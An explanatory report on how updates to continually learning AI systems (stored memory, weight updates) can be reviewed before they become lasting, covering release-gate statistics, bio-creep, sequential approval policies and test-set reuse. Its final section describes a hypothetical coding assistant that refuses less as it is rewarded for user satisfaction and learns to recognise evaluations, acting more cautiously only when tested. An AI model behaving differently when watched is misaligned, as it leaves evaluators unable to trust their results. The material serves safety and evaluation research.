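# Reviewing updates to continuously learning AI systems before they become lasting

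## How a deployed AI system changes, and where review fits

Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour caused by its experience in use. A coding assistant may stop proposing a kind of edit that its users keep undoing, or a chatbot may remember for months that somebody is vegetarian. Until recently, developers of most AI products trained a model, tested it, released it and left it alone until the next version was ready. If a system keeps changing after release, somebody has to check those changes too, and may now have only a few hours to do so. How much checking a change needs depends on which part of the system changed and whether anyone can undo it.

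### Training, freezing and testing

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which consist of very large numbers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random. Training repeatedly compares the network's output on examples with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. For most chatbots, a later stage of training uses a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), a journalist's survey of the field, describes what a model knows as a snapshot of its weights at one moment. Engineers save these snapshots as files called checkpoints, which they can later test, release or restore.

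IBM's *What is continual learning?* describes the traditional order of work as choosing the purpose, assembling the data, training, testing, validating and deploying. After deployment, the model's weights stay fixed. A user's praise does not change them, though the company may keep the conversation and train a later version on it.

Test results stay valid for longer when a system is frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) explains why in terms of z, the system's internal state, which includes its weights and anything it has stored or received so far. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z is the same at every moment and for every user, so the distribution depends on x alone. If a request gets a harmful answer once in a thousand tries during testing, then,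 apart from sampling error, it will do so at the same rate later and for other users. In a system that learns, z becomes z(s, t), the state after turn t of session s, but testers have measured behaviour only at the starting state z(0, 0). Two users who began with identical systems may end up with rather different ones.

A test result can stop applying to a model even when its weights are frozen. Users may start sending kinds of requests that the test never covered, which is drift in the data rather than in the model. Developers also place standing instructions before every conversation, and a new instruction can alter behaviour without changing any weights. But these are departures from a known baseline. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many methods for evaluating models and making them behave as intended assume that a single static base model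 exists.

### What changes, and for whom

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by what carries experience forward. Their scheme has one category for frozen systems and three levels of learning. A single product can combine these levels.

| Case | What persists | Who is affected | Reading and deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing to read |
| Learning within a session | The text of the session, until it ends | The user in that session | Easy: the text is mostly on the screen, and a new session starts clean |
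| Stored memory | Text or data in an external store, across sessions | Usually one user; everyone who shares the store if it is common | Possible in principle, depending on what the product shows |
| Changed weights | New numbers inside the model, across all later sessions | Usually everyone who uses that model; one customer if the weights are separate | Hard: nobody can read a lesson off the numbers, and removal usually means restoring an older checkpoint |

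A chatbot learns within a session when it takes account of something typed five minutes earlier. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as the lowest level of continual learning. It matters less here because the change disappears when the session ends, and lasting change starts with stored memory.

Stored memory takes many forms. A chatbot may keep facts about its user. An agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or file editor, may keep notes on past jobs or revise its own written instructions. Software now compiles ChatGPT's memory, which users originally dictated. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), the first version, in April 2024, depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats and writes memories without such requests. The June 2026 version builds on that process and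 also revises entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one.

Text has an advantage for reviewers. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an essay on research priorities, points out that people can edit text memories in any way they want. Actual products offer less. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, the summary shown to users may omit details, so someone who reads only the summary may miss an entry that matters. The list of sources under a response may also not show every factor behind it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but leaves the original in place. To remove the fact completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat in which it first came up, and any copies in files or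 connected apps.

Changes to weights are harder still to review. Teaching a model one lesson usually changes a great many weights slightly, and those same weights also hold everything else the model can do. That is why networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when new training overwrites them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that a model's habit of refusing harmful requests sits in the same weights that an update changes, with no barrier to protect it. Developers can partly avoid these problems by leaving the base model alone and training a small set of extra weights on top, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Removing the extra weights restores the base model exactly, but they are no easier to read than the rest.

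The fourfold scheme leaves out how far a system can change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in the same series as *Angles of attack*, distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. It argues that the danger is much greater when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and greater still when many copies of the system share them. If text memories lead a system astray, a developer can delete them to recover the tested model. Reversing weight updates is harder. These differences are matters of degree, and a large shared store of text that no person reads could be worse than a small weight change for one customer.

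One case can also lead to another. According to OpenAI's help page, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. A detail saved in one user's stored memory can in this way influence the weights of a model that serves everybody. Deleting the memory afterwards would not by itself remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

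### One update, from observation to the next round

The steps below show how a developer might update a coding assistant's weights from user feedback. Their order is close to the one that *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes for the coding model at the software company Cursor, where a full round takes about five hours. The partial release in step 5 is not part of that description but is common in online services.

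1. People use the current version, and the developer records what they do with its output: which edits they keep, which they undo, when they write back in annoyance.
2. Software turns these records into a reward signal. An edit that survives scores well, and one that the user throws away scores badly.
3. A training run adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The result is a candidate, an updated version that nobody has yet accepted for general use.
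4. The developer tries the candidate on a held-out test set, a collection of cases kept out of training so that they give an unbiased measure. Where the candidate has to pass before it can go further, the test serves as a release gate.
5. A small share of users receives the candidate, and the developer raises the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. This is a staged rollout. Some developers also keep a user holdout, a group that stays on the older version for comparison.
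6. The candidate goes to everyone.
7. People use the new version, their reactions supply the next reward signal, and the next training run starts from the new weights.

The review window opens at the end of step 3, when the candidate exists, and closes at steps 6 and 7, when the candidate has become the version that everyone uses and that later learning builds on. The window excludes data collection and training, so a five-hour cycle leaves much less than five hours for review unless the developer lets one round overlap with the next.

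Full release and further learning usually happen together, but they can happen separately. If the developer uses the reactions of the first 5 per cent of users in the next training run, later learning builds on the candidate before the other 95 per cent have encountered it. A staged rollout can therefore look cautious even though the candidate is already affecting later training.

Stored memory goes through a similar cycle in much less time. A conversation supplies the observation, software writes an entry, and the entry can shape the user's next session. Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing a system after every such step would be ideal but is infeasible when the steps are frequent and differ from user to user. But a developer can test the entry-writing process in advance, using invented users and long artificial histories.

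An update is lasting if later updates build on it or if nobody can withdraw its effects. A new weight update usually meets neither condition, because the developer can roll it back by restoring the earlier checkpoint. After ten more rounds of updates, that rollback would also discard ten rounds of learning, including any repairs, so the developer has a reason to tolerate a fault in the original update or patch over it. Rollback also restores only the model. Records of how people behaved under the faulty version stay in the training data unless somebody removes them, and the bad code the assistant wrote in the meantime stays in customers' programs.

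OpenAI has described a change in its models that persisted after the company fixed the cause. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The cause was a reward signal that favoured metaphors about creatures, used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to other modes. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, is that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. By then, GPT-5.5 had already started training, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins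 came from* (2026). The habit remained in that model's weights, so the company added a written instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction. Goblins are easy to notice, and OpenAI's staff saw them as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. A less visible habit could have passed from version to version in the same way.

### New versions and continuous learning

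The goblin episode happened across separate releases, so strictly speaking it is not a case of continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions and one-off retraining that a user initiates from their definition, because their concern is with learning that is both continuous and autonomous. The distinction matters because much of what people know about reviewing updates comes from periodic releases.

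How often releases appear is a poor guide to which kind of change is under way. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, lists five new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its 30 September issue, and according to the news reports it links to, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart. Companies can prepare several versions side by side, so each may have been tested for far longer than a week. They have less freedom to do this when every round of learning starts from the result of the last, because they must either finish reviewing one candidate before the next round begins or build the next round on a candidate still under review.

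Periodic releases also let a developer restart training from an older checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the company built the model on the same open-source checkpoint as its predecessor, Composer 2. Restarting discards the weight changes made since that checkpoint, good and bad, though the training data can bring some of them back.

Cursor's hours-long cycle falls between continual learning and periodic releases. Use of the product drives the updates, as in continual learning, but the company tests each one as a discrete checkpoint before deploying it, as it would a new version. Experience with periodic releases is a fair guide to how to review such systems, though not to how long the review takes. It is a weaker guide when each user's copy changes on its own, because there is no single candidate version to test.

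### Why developers want shorter cycles, and how far they have gone

A frozen model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data, and the model repeats an error however often users correct it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026), an industry newsletter, describes the usual routine in companies that run AI agents, in which a failure leads to a support ticket and a patched instruction, and the same class of mistake later returns. Companies that feed a model the same documents at the start of every session also pay to process them every time. Personalisation is another reason to let a model keep learning, because much of what an experienced employee knows about one firm or client is never written down as a rule.

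Memory can become outdated too. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's older saved memories relied on users to keep them up to date and could contradict one another. This was part of OpenAI's case for rewriting them automatically. Developers also have a technical reason to update weights quickly. Learning from feedback works best when the feedback concerns the outputs of the model being trained, and in a slow cycle the data describe a version that the developer has already replaced.

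At the end of 2026, some kinds of learning are much more widespread than others. Practically every chatbot learns within a session. Stored memory is a mass-market product. OpenAI describes applying it to hundreds of millions of users, and planned to extend the automatic version from paying customers in the United States to free accounts within weeks of the June launch. It is more cautious with its healthcare product and regulated corporate workspaces, where the improved memory is off by default. Systems do not always learn well from what they store. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested leading models, with and without dedicated memory systems, in six fields from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, and found that agents often overfit to whatever they had just observed. This gives reviewers a reason to check stored lessons as well as weights, since a conclusion drawn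 from one odd case will carry over into the next session.

Routine weight updates from live use remain uncommon. Cursor's is the clearest public case in a widely used language model. There are also narrower products. MVTec Software, for example, has added a continual-learning feature to its industrial image inspection tools, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes the feature as a way to adapt to changing production conditions. The newsletter Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use, but that figure includes firms that update memory or instructions rather than weights. It reports that the cheaper methods are arriving first, often with a person still approving each change, while companies hold back from weight updates until they have good answers on forgetting, poisoned data and rollback. The newsletter guesses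 that weight updates will take hold first where the volume of work is high and the feedback is clear, which makes coding an obvious candidate.

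## What the statistics of testing allow in a short review window

A short review window limits how many conversations a developer can observe with a candidate and how long it can track their outcomes. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day on its current version and another 100,000 on a candidate, and produces a new candidate every five hours. If traffic is steady, its developer can observe about 21,000 conversations on each version in that time.

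### Rare harms

Suppose the current version gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the candidate does so in 2. A developer who compares them has to fix two probabilities in advance. One is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe, conventionally 5 per cent. The other is the power of the test, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, conventionally 80 per cent. Each group then needs roughly

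n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 1.96 is the value from the normal distribution for a two-sided error of 5 per cent, and 0.84 is the value for 80 per cent power. For rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the answer is about 2.35 million conversations per group, or about 24 days of traffic. In five hours each version handles about 21,000. The developer should expect 0.2 harmful conversations from the current version and 0.4 from the candidate, which is less than one event in either group.

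The same formula gives very different answers for common harms. Each row below describes a doubling of the harm rate.

| Rate before doubling | Conversations per group | Time at 100,000 a day | Time at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 33 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 5.6 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 2.4 days | 34 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 24 days | 5.6 hours |
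| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | 235 days | 2.4 days |

A five-hour test will usually find no cases of the rarer harms. A candidate that gives harmful answers at a rate of 2 in 100,000 has about a 66 per cent chance of completing 21,000 conversations without one, and the safer version has an 81 per cent chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the data are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any rate up to about 3/n. (The bound is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05.) For 21,000 clean conversations, the bound is 1 in 7,000, about fourteen times the rate the developer started with. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean conversations, or three days of testing. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings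 of investigating safety signals*, warn that the absence of an event in trials does not show that there is no risk.

These figures hold only if the developer recognises every harmful conversation and never mistakes a harmless one for a harmful one. Hammad and colleagues point out that random misclassification of outcomes tends to make a real difference look smaller, and for rare events this effect is severe. If software flags the harmful conversations but also 1 in every 1,000 harmless ones, the developer is comparing rates of about 101 and 102 in 100,000. Each group then needs about 160 million conversations, or more than four years of traffic. People can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, about 100 a day per version, but that only brings the requirement back to 24 days.

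### Harms that take time to appear

Some harms can't be detected on the day they happen. After an update, a coding assistant might start writing programs that pass their tests but fail when a customer's database grows. If the failure takes two weeks to appear and updates arrive every five hours, the developer will have accepted about 67 more updates (14 × 24 / 5) by then. Rolling back that update would undo those 67 as well.

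Medicine has much longer delays. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses a blood test for early cancer, which its developers judge against diagnoses made within 30 months. A system updated every five hours would go through almost 4,400 versions in that time. The test result may also change what doctors and patients do next, so it can be hard to establish whether the result was correct even after 30 months.

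Each version is in use for only five hours, so at 100,000 conversations a day it collects at most about 21,000, and waiting longer does not add more. Data from successive versions can show that the product has become worse over a month, especially if the developer has kept a holdout group of users on an old version, but they are much weaker evidence about which update was responsible. A developer can instead test for earlier signs, such as users abandoning a task, but the test is useful only to the extent that those signs predict the later harm.

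### What a release gate does with too little data

A developer has to accept or reject a candidate even when the data are inconclusive. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes two similar-sounding rules that give opposite results in that case. Let D̂ be the candidate's estimated performance minus the current version's, σ the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its random error), ε the non-inferiority margin, and z = 1.645. Under a "no detected harm" rule, the developer releases the candidate if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε, which holds unless the data show a loss larger than the margin. Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer releases it only if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε, which requires the data to exclude such a loss. In the paper's worked example, the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and σ is 0.10. The candidate passes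 the first rule with probability 0.558 and the second with probability 0.00083.

Shortening the window makes the first rule more lenient and the second stricter. Cutting the data to a quarter doubles the standard error, to 0.20 in this example. The bad candidate now passes the first rule about 81 per cent of the time. It still passes the second rule less than 1 per cent of the time, but a candidate exactly as good as the current version passes that rule only 8 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent. A team on a five-hour cycle that adopts the second rule for rare harms will therefore release almost nothing, and will be strongly tempted to use the first rule instead.

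### Many approvals in a row

An update every five hours comes to 1,752 a year. If none of them had any effect and each faced a test with a 5 per cent error rate, about 88 would pass. Harmful updates would pass less often. The chance that at least one ineffective update passes exceeds a half after 14 tests, or about three days. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the tests. Spread over a year, 5 per cent becomes about 1 in 35,000 per test, and each test needs nearly four times as much data to keep its power. Collecting that data would take a longer review window than the developer has.

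Stricter tests do not prevent another kind of decline, in which every approval is correct. With a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point, an update that lowers accuracy by half a point is acceptable by definition. Twenty such updates, over about four days, lower it by ten points. The developer would not easily notice a single step, because telling 90 per cent accuracy from 89.5 takes about 58,000 conversations per group, which take 14 hours to collect.

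Statisticians met this problem in drug trials and named it bio-creep. A slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next trial, where the same thing can happen again. It is less clear how often this happens. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 non-inferiority trials 10,000 times each. In their middle scenario, 69 per cent of the new treatments entering trials were truly worse than the standard. For the median trial, a treatment that passed then had a 56 per cent chance of being worse. That scenario is an assumption, though, and actual trial results are more reassuring. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials and found, to their surprise, that the new treatments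 were slightly better on average. They concluded that bio-creep was "not imminent, at least on average".

Together, the two studies suggest that wide margins allow a decline, but that the quality of the treatments entering trials has so far mostly prevented one. That protection may not carry over to AI updates. Drug companies spend years selecting candidates before paying for a large trial, while updates from an automated training run go to testing without that selection.

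*Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new antibiotic in a network with the same gold-standard treatment, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. A constant comparator has a weakness when used for software that is supposed to keep improving, and the clearest example comes from medical AI.

### Approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests

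Feng and colleagues wrote when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers change approved software under a plan agreed in advance. They asked what rule such a plan should contain. At each time step in their model, the manufacturer proposes a new version, new monitoring data arrive, and an automatic policy decides which version doctors should use. The manufacturer may propose anything, including bad changes, and may learn from earlier decisions. Each candidate lapses after a maximum waiting time. Running tests one after another with no fixed end is called online hypothesis testing.

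The policy needs a definition of an acceptable change. Write m_k(f) for the performance of version f on measure k. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one.

An update may lose a little on some measures, within the margin ε_k, if it gains on another. The null hypothesis in each test is that the change is unacceptable, so approval requires enough evidence to reject it. For a diagnostic program, the measures are usually sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

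Updates that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable change. With a margin of 0.05, version B may gain 0.01 in sensitivity over version A and lose 0.04 in specificity. Version C may then lose 0.04 in sensitivity relative to B and gain 0.01 in specificity. Both updates satisfy the rule, yet C is worse than A by 0.03 on both measures.

A reviewer could follow one of two simple policies. The first, which Feng and colleagues call Baseline, requires a candidate to be acceptable relative to the first approved version. The second, Reset, requires it to be acceptable relative to the version now in use. Each test has an error rate of 5 per cent, but neither policy limits the errors that build up over a long series of tests.

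For that purpose, the researchers defined two new error rates. The first, the Bad Approval Count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of W time steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved before it, so bio-creep counts as an error even when each step was within the margin. The second rate divides bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. It is less strict and suits a manufacturer who tolerates occasional drops as long as the product improves. A companion ratio limits false benchmarks in the same way. The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equivalent versions.

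Three established techniques keep these rates under a chosen limit:

- Alpha-investing treats permitted error as a budget. Each new candidate's tests spend part of it, and spent amounts return when the tests drop out of the window. The policy for the second error rate also earns budget from each new benchmark. With a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps, an even split leaves about 0.013 per candidate.
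- Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in order. The candidate faces the oldest approved version first, then the next, and stops at its first failure. A wrong approval would have to get past the first version for which the candidate is truly unacceptable, so the comparisons do not need separate shares of the budget.
- Group-sequential testing allows several looks at the data as they accumulate. The test divides its error allowance among the looks, so that repeated checking does not raise the chance of a lucky pass.

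The researchers compared six policies in simulations, with 50 runs of each and a margin of 0.05 for both measures. In the first scenario, designed to provoke bio-creep, each of up to 200 proposals was worse by 0.025 on one measure and better by 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures alternating roles. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, more ordinary scenario, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing body of data for 40 steps.

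| Policy | Slowly worsening proposals: sensitivity and specificity at the end | Rising and falling proposals: both at the end | Retraining on more data: average sensitivity / specificity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Reset | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
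| Limit on Bad Approval Count | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Limit on the ratios | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.86 |

Reset failed in the first scenario, where it approved about ten versions, compared with about two under the error-controlled policies, and lost about seven points on each measure. Baseline failed in the second scenario, where the first version was weak. Because it compared every candidate with that first version, it did not protect later improvements. Once the product had improved, almost any later version still beat the first, and Baseline approved 43 of them, good and bad. The two error-controlled policies did well in both scenarios because they required each candidate to be acceptable relative to every previously approved version.

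The drawback of the cautious policies was slower improvement. In the retraining scenario, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 0.95, but the cautious ones took longer to get there and so had lower averages. In a fourth scenario, where each proposal improved on the current version by four points, approving everything averaged 0.79 and limiting bad approvals averaged 0.75.

The guarantee is also weaker when updates are frequent. A window of 15 steps lasts over a year for a manufacturer that updates monthly, but only about three days at five hours per update. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window then permits more than twenty a year. Lengthening the window to a year would restore the guarantee but exhaust the budget, since the policy would hardly ever regain any of it. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the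 benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling changes in between. *BRIDGE* (2026), a proposal for an acceptance gate, lists this line of work among the approaches closest to its own and notes that it tests updates on a single stream of live data.

### When the population changes

The guarantees assume a constant population and data source. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. When the patients changed but the ranking of versions did not, error rates stayed nearly the same. When the ranking kept changing, so that a version that was usually worse looked better for a while, good past performance was no longer evidence of good future performance, and the limit on bad approvals failed. The approved version ended at about 0.63 on both measures, while the unmodified first version scored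 0.77.

A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), allows the population to shift at every step, even in response to the software's own decisions, provided that no shift raises any version's expected loss by more than a known amount. No single approval rule suits every pattern of change, so Feng's method runs several side by side, ranging from one that approves every update to one that approves none. After each batch of data, it multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to sum to one, so rules that have done badly soon have little influence.

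The method also lets the software abstain from making a prediction, which in a hospital might mean referring the patient to a doctor. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss δ. Given the bound on shifts, and with suitable settings, the average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin, because the method can always abstain. In four simulations of 50 steps, a version that combined 12 rules did as well as or better than the best fixed rule. Repeated testing against a baseline worked well in stable conditions but badly when the shifts were timed to follow its approvals.

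Feng also tested the method on real intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, with quarterly retraining. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the new method kept the average at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075. On Yelp reviews, the average error of a model that predicts star ratings and was left unchanged after January 2008 grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over ten years. Freezing a model therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a long review does harm if the old version is deteriorating in the meantime.

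However, the method requires correct labels for every monitored case at every step, and it tracks only one measure of performance. A chatbot also has no equally natural way to abstain. Its developer can return to an older version, but the penalty for doing so is not fixed, because changing conditions affect that version too.

### Why a held-out test set wears out

A developer with too little live data will rely on its held-out test set, which gives a result within minutes. That result is unbiased only while the candidate updates are independent of the test cases. Any finite test set contains accidental patterns, and a candidate can score well by matching them. When the developer trains each new round from the candidates that passed, information about these patterns enters the model, even though nobody has trained it on the test cases. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each new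 candidate depends on earlier results.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. An imaginary analyst picked the attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, then kept those whose correlation in the held-out data was also large enough and had the same sign. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set, but would have scored 50 per cent on fresh data.

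Developers usually learn less from a release gate than that analyst saw, often only whether a model passed or failed, but even this is enough to overfit a test set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 modifications on one test set of 100 cases. The initial model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer slightly changed one irrelevant coefficient at a time and continued in any direction that was approved. With an ordinary 10 per cent error rate for each test, the gate approved at least one inferior model in 75 per cent of runs. By the end, the tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, when the true figure had fallen by 0.025. This case is worse than typical, because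 the developer was trying to overfit and the test set was small. However, a system updated every five hours would go through 50 modifications in about ten days.

In the same study, corrections that divided the permitted error among the tests kept the chance of any bad approval at 10 per cent. The plain Bonferroni correction loses power because it has to cover every path the developer might have taken, and T tests with pass-or-fail answers give 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates. Feng and colleagues recovered power by passing the error allowance of an approved modification on to later tests, and by having the developer specify in advance how it expected to update the model. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 tests of mostly beneficial updates, their best procedure approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with 2 for Bonferroni.

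Another approach limits what the developer learns from each test. The Thresholdout method of Dwork and colleagues compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. This allows one test set to be used for a very large number of candidates, as long as few of them overfit.

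The alternative is fresh test data for every candidate, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe as the textbook advice. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of tests, whereas for candidates fixed in advance it grows only with the logarithm of that number. In the worst case, according to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), simply reusing the same data gives no better guarantee than splitting it into a separate part for each test. Adding noise to the answers reduces the growth to roughly the square root of the number of tests. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, use this result to design a scheme that charges a fee for each test to pay for new samples. For a user whose tests depend on earlier answers, the total cost of M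 tests grows with √M. For 1,752 updates a year, that means a factor of about 42 instead of 1,752, but the constants in such results are large, and Feng and colleagues judge that many medical applications could not meet the resulting requirements.

Marking fresh test data also takes time. Suppose a candidate update arrives every five hours, each is tested on 1,000 new cases, and an expert needs five minutes to mark each case. Each update would then need 83 hours of marking, so about 17 experts would have to work around the clock. If the model were 90 per cent accurate, this test would measure its accuracy to within about two percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to detect a half-point loss.

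### What large services can learn quickly

Big companies have far more than 100,000 conversations a day, so they can quickly detect increases in frequent harms that software can score at once, such as crashes, refusals of ordinary requests or edits that users undo. At 10 million conversations a day per version, even a harm whose rate doubles from 1 in 100,000 conversations shows up in under six hours, if detection is perfect.

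Detection is often the bottleneck. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies the scarcity of labels, meaning verified correct answers, as a main obstacle in clinical AI, where data on the software's use may be plentiful. Reviewers can reduce the number of labels they need by labelling only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree, since the others cannot contribute to a difference between them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reports that the two versions agree on 80 to 99.9 per cent of traffic for realistic updates. In its experiments, 98 per cent of benign updates, such as routine retraining, needed no labels. This is good evidence that some checks can be done within hours. The method's guarantees apply where the risk depends only on the models' predictions, as with a program that sorts images into categories.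 Two chatbots seldom give the same answer word for word, so a developer would first need a reliable way to decide which differences matter.

Where a developer can simulate the test cases, it can generate fresh data with little effort. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this to AI systems that analyse data, for instance to decide whether two drugs are equivalent. The method freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the correct conclusion is known to be negative. A version goes into use only if the upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is within a set limit. Over any number of updates, the chance of ever deploying a version whose true rate exceeds that limit stays below a figure set in advance. The guarantee covers only errors under the simulated conditions. It is therefore strong for statistical analysis,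 where those conditions are well defined, but would be weaker for conversations with people, whose behaviour is much harder to simulate.

Heavy traffic also helps less with harms concentrated in a small group. If 1 per cent of users write in a particular language, a doubling of their harm rate from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 takes more than two days to detect at 100,000 conversations a day, compared with 33 minutes for the same doubling across all users. A faster test does not reduce the number of people harmed before the increase is detected. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 47 harmful conversations with the candidate, roughly 23 more than the current version would have produced.

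When harms are delayed, a higher volume of conversations leads to more harm before anyone notices, because the delay is the same at any scale. Suppose a fault adds 1 harm per 100,000 conversations, passes from version to version, and causes harms that take two weeks to appear. At 10 million conversations a day, it will have caused about 1,400 extra harms by the time the first ones come to light.

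## Whether tests on one version can vouch for later versions

A developer who cannot test every candidate version thoroughly may test only one that way and rely on the result for later versions. How long this stays reasonable depends on how far updates move the system from the tested version and whether anyone can predict or limit that movement.

### How an evaluation expires

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Barez describes how ordinary use could make these findings wrong within six months, even without an attacker.

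CodeBot may become better at exploiting software than it was when evaluators measured it, because it learns from conversations in which security researchers discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. It may also refuse less often. Users often push back when it refuses, and many of them are developers with a legitimate purpose. If the reward signal reflects user satisfaction, giving way usually scores well, so CodeBot refuses less over thousands of conversations. Laboratory experiments have found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise tests. Evaluators write more formally and probe more systematically than customers do, and CodeBot may become more cautious whenever it meets that style.

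Running the old tests again would reveal new capabilities and weaker refusals, but not that CodeBot had learned to recognise tests, because CodeBot would pass them. Repeated testing could even teach it to recognise them. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that models may adapt to evaluations that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into learning. A developer can reduce this risk by testing a copy with learning switched off, but an outside evaluator with access only to the live product cannot.

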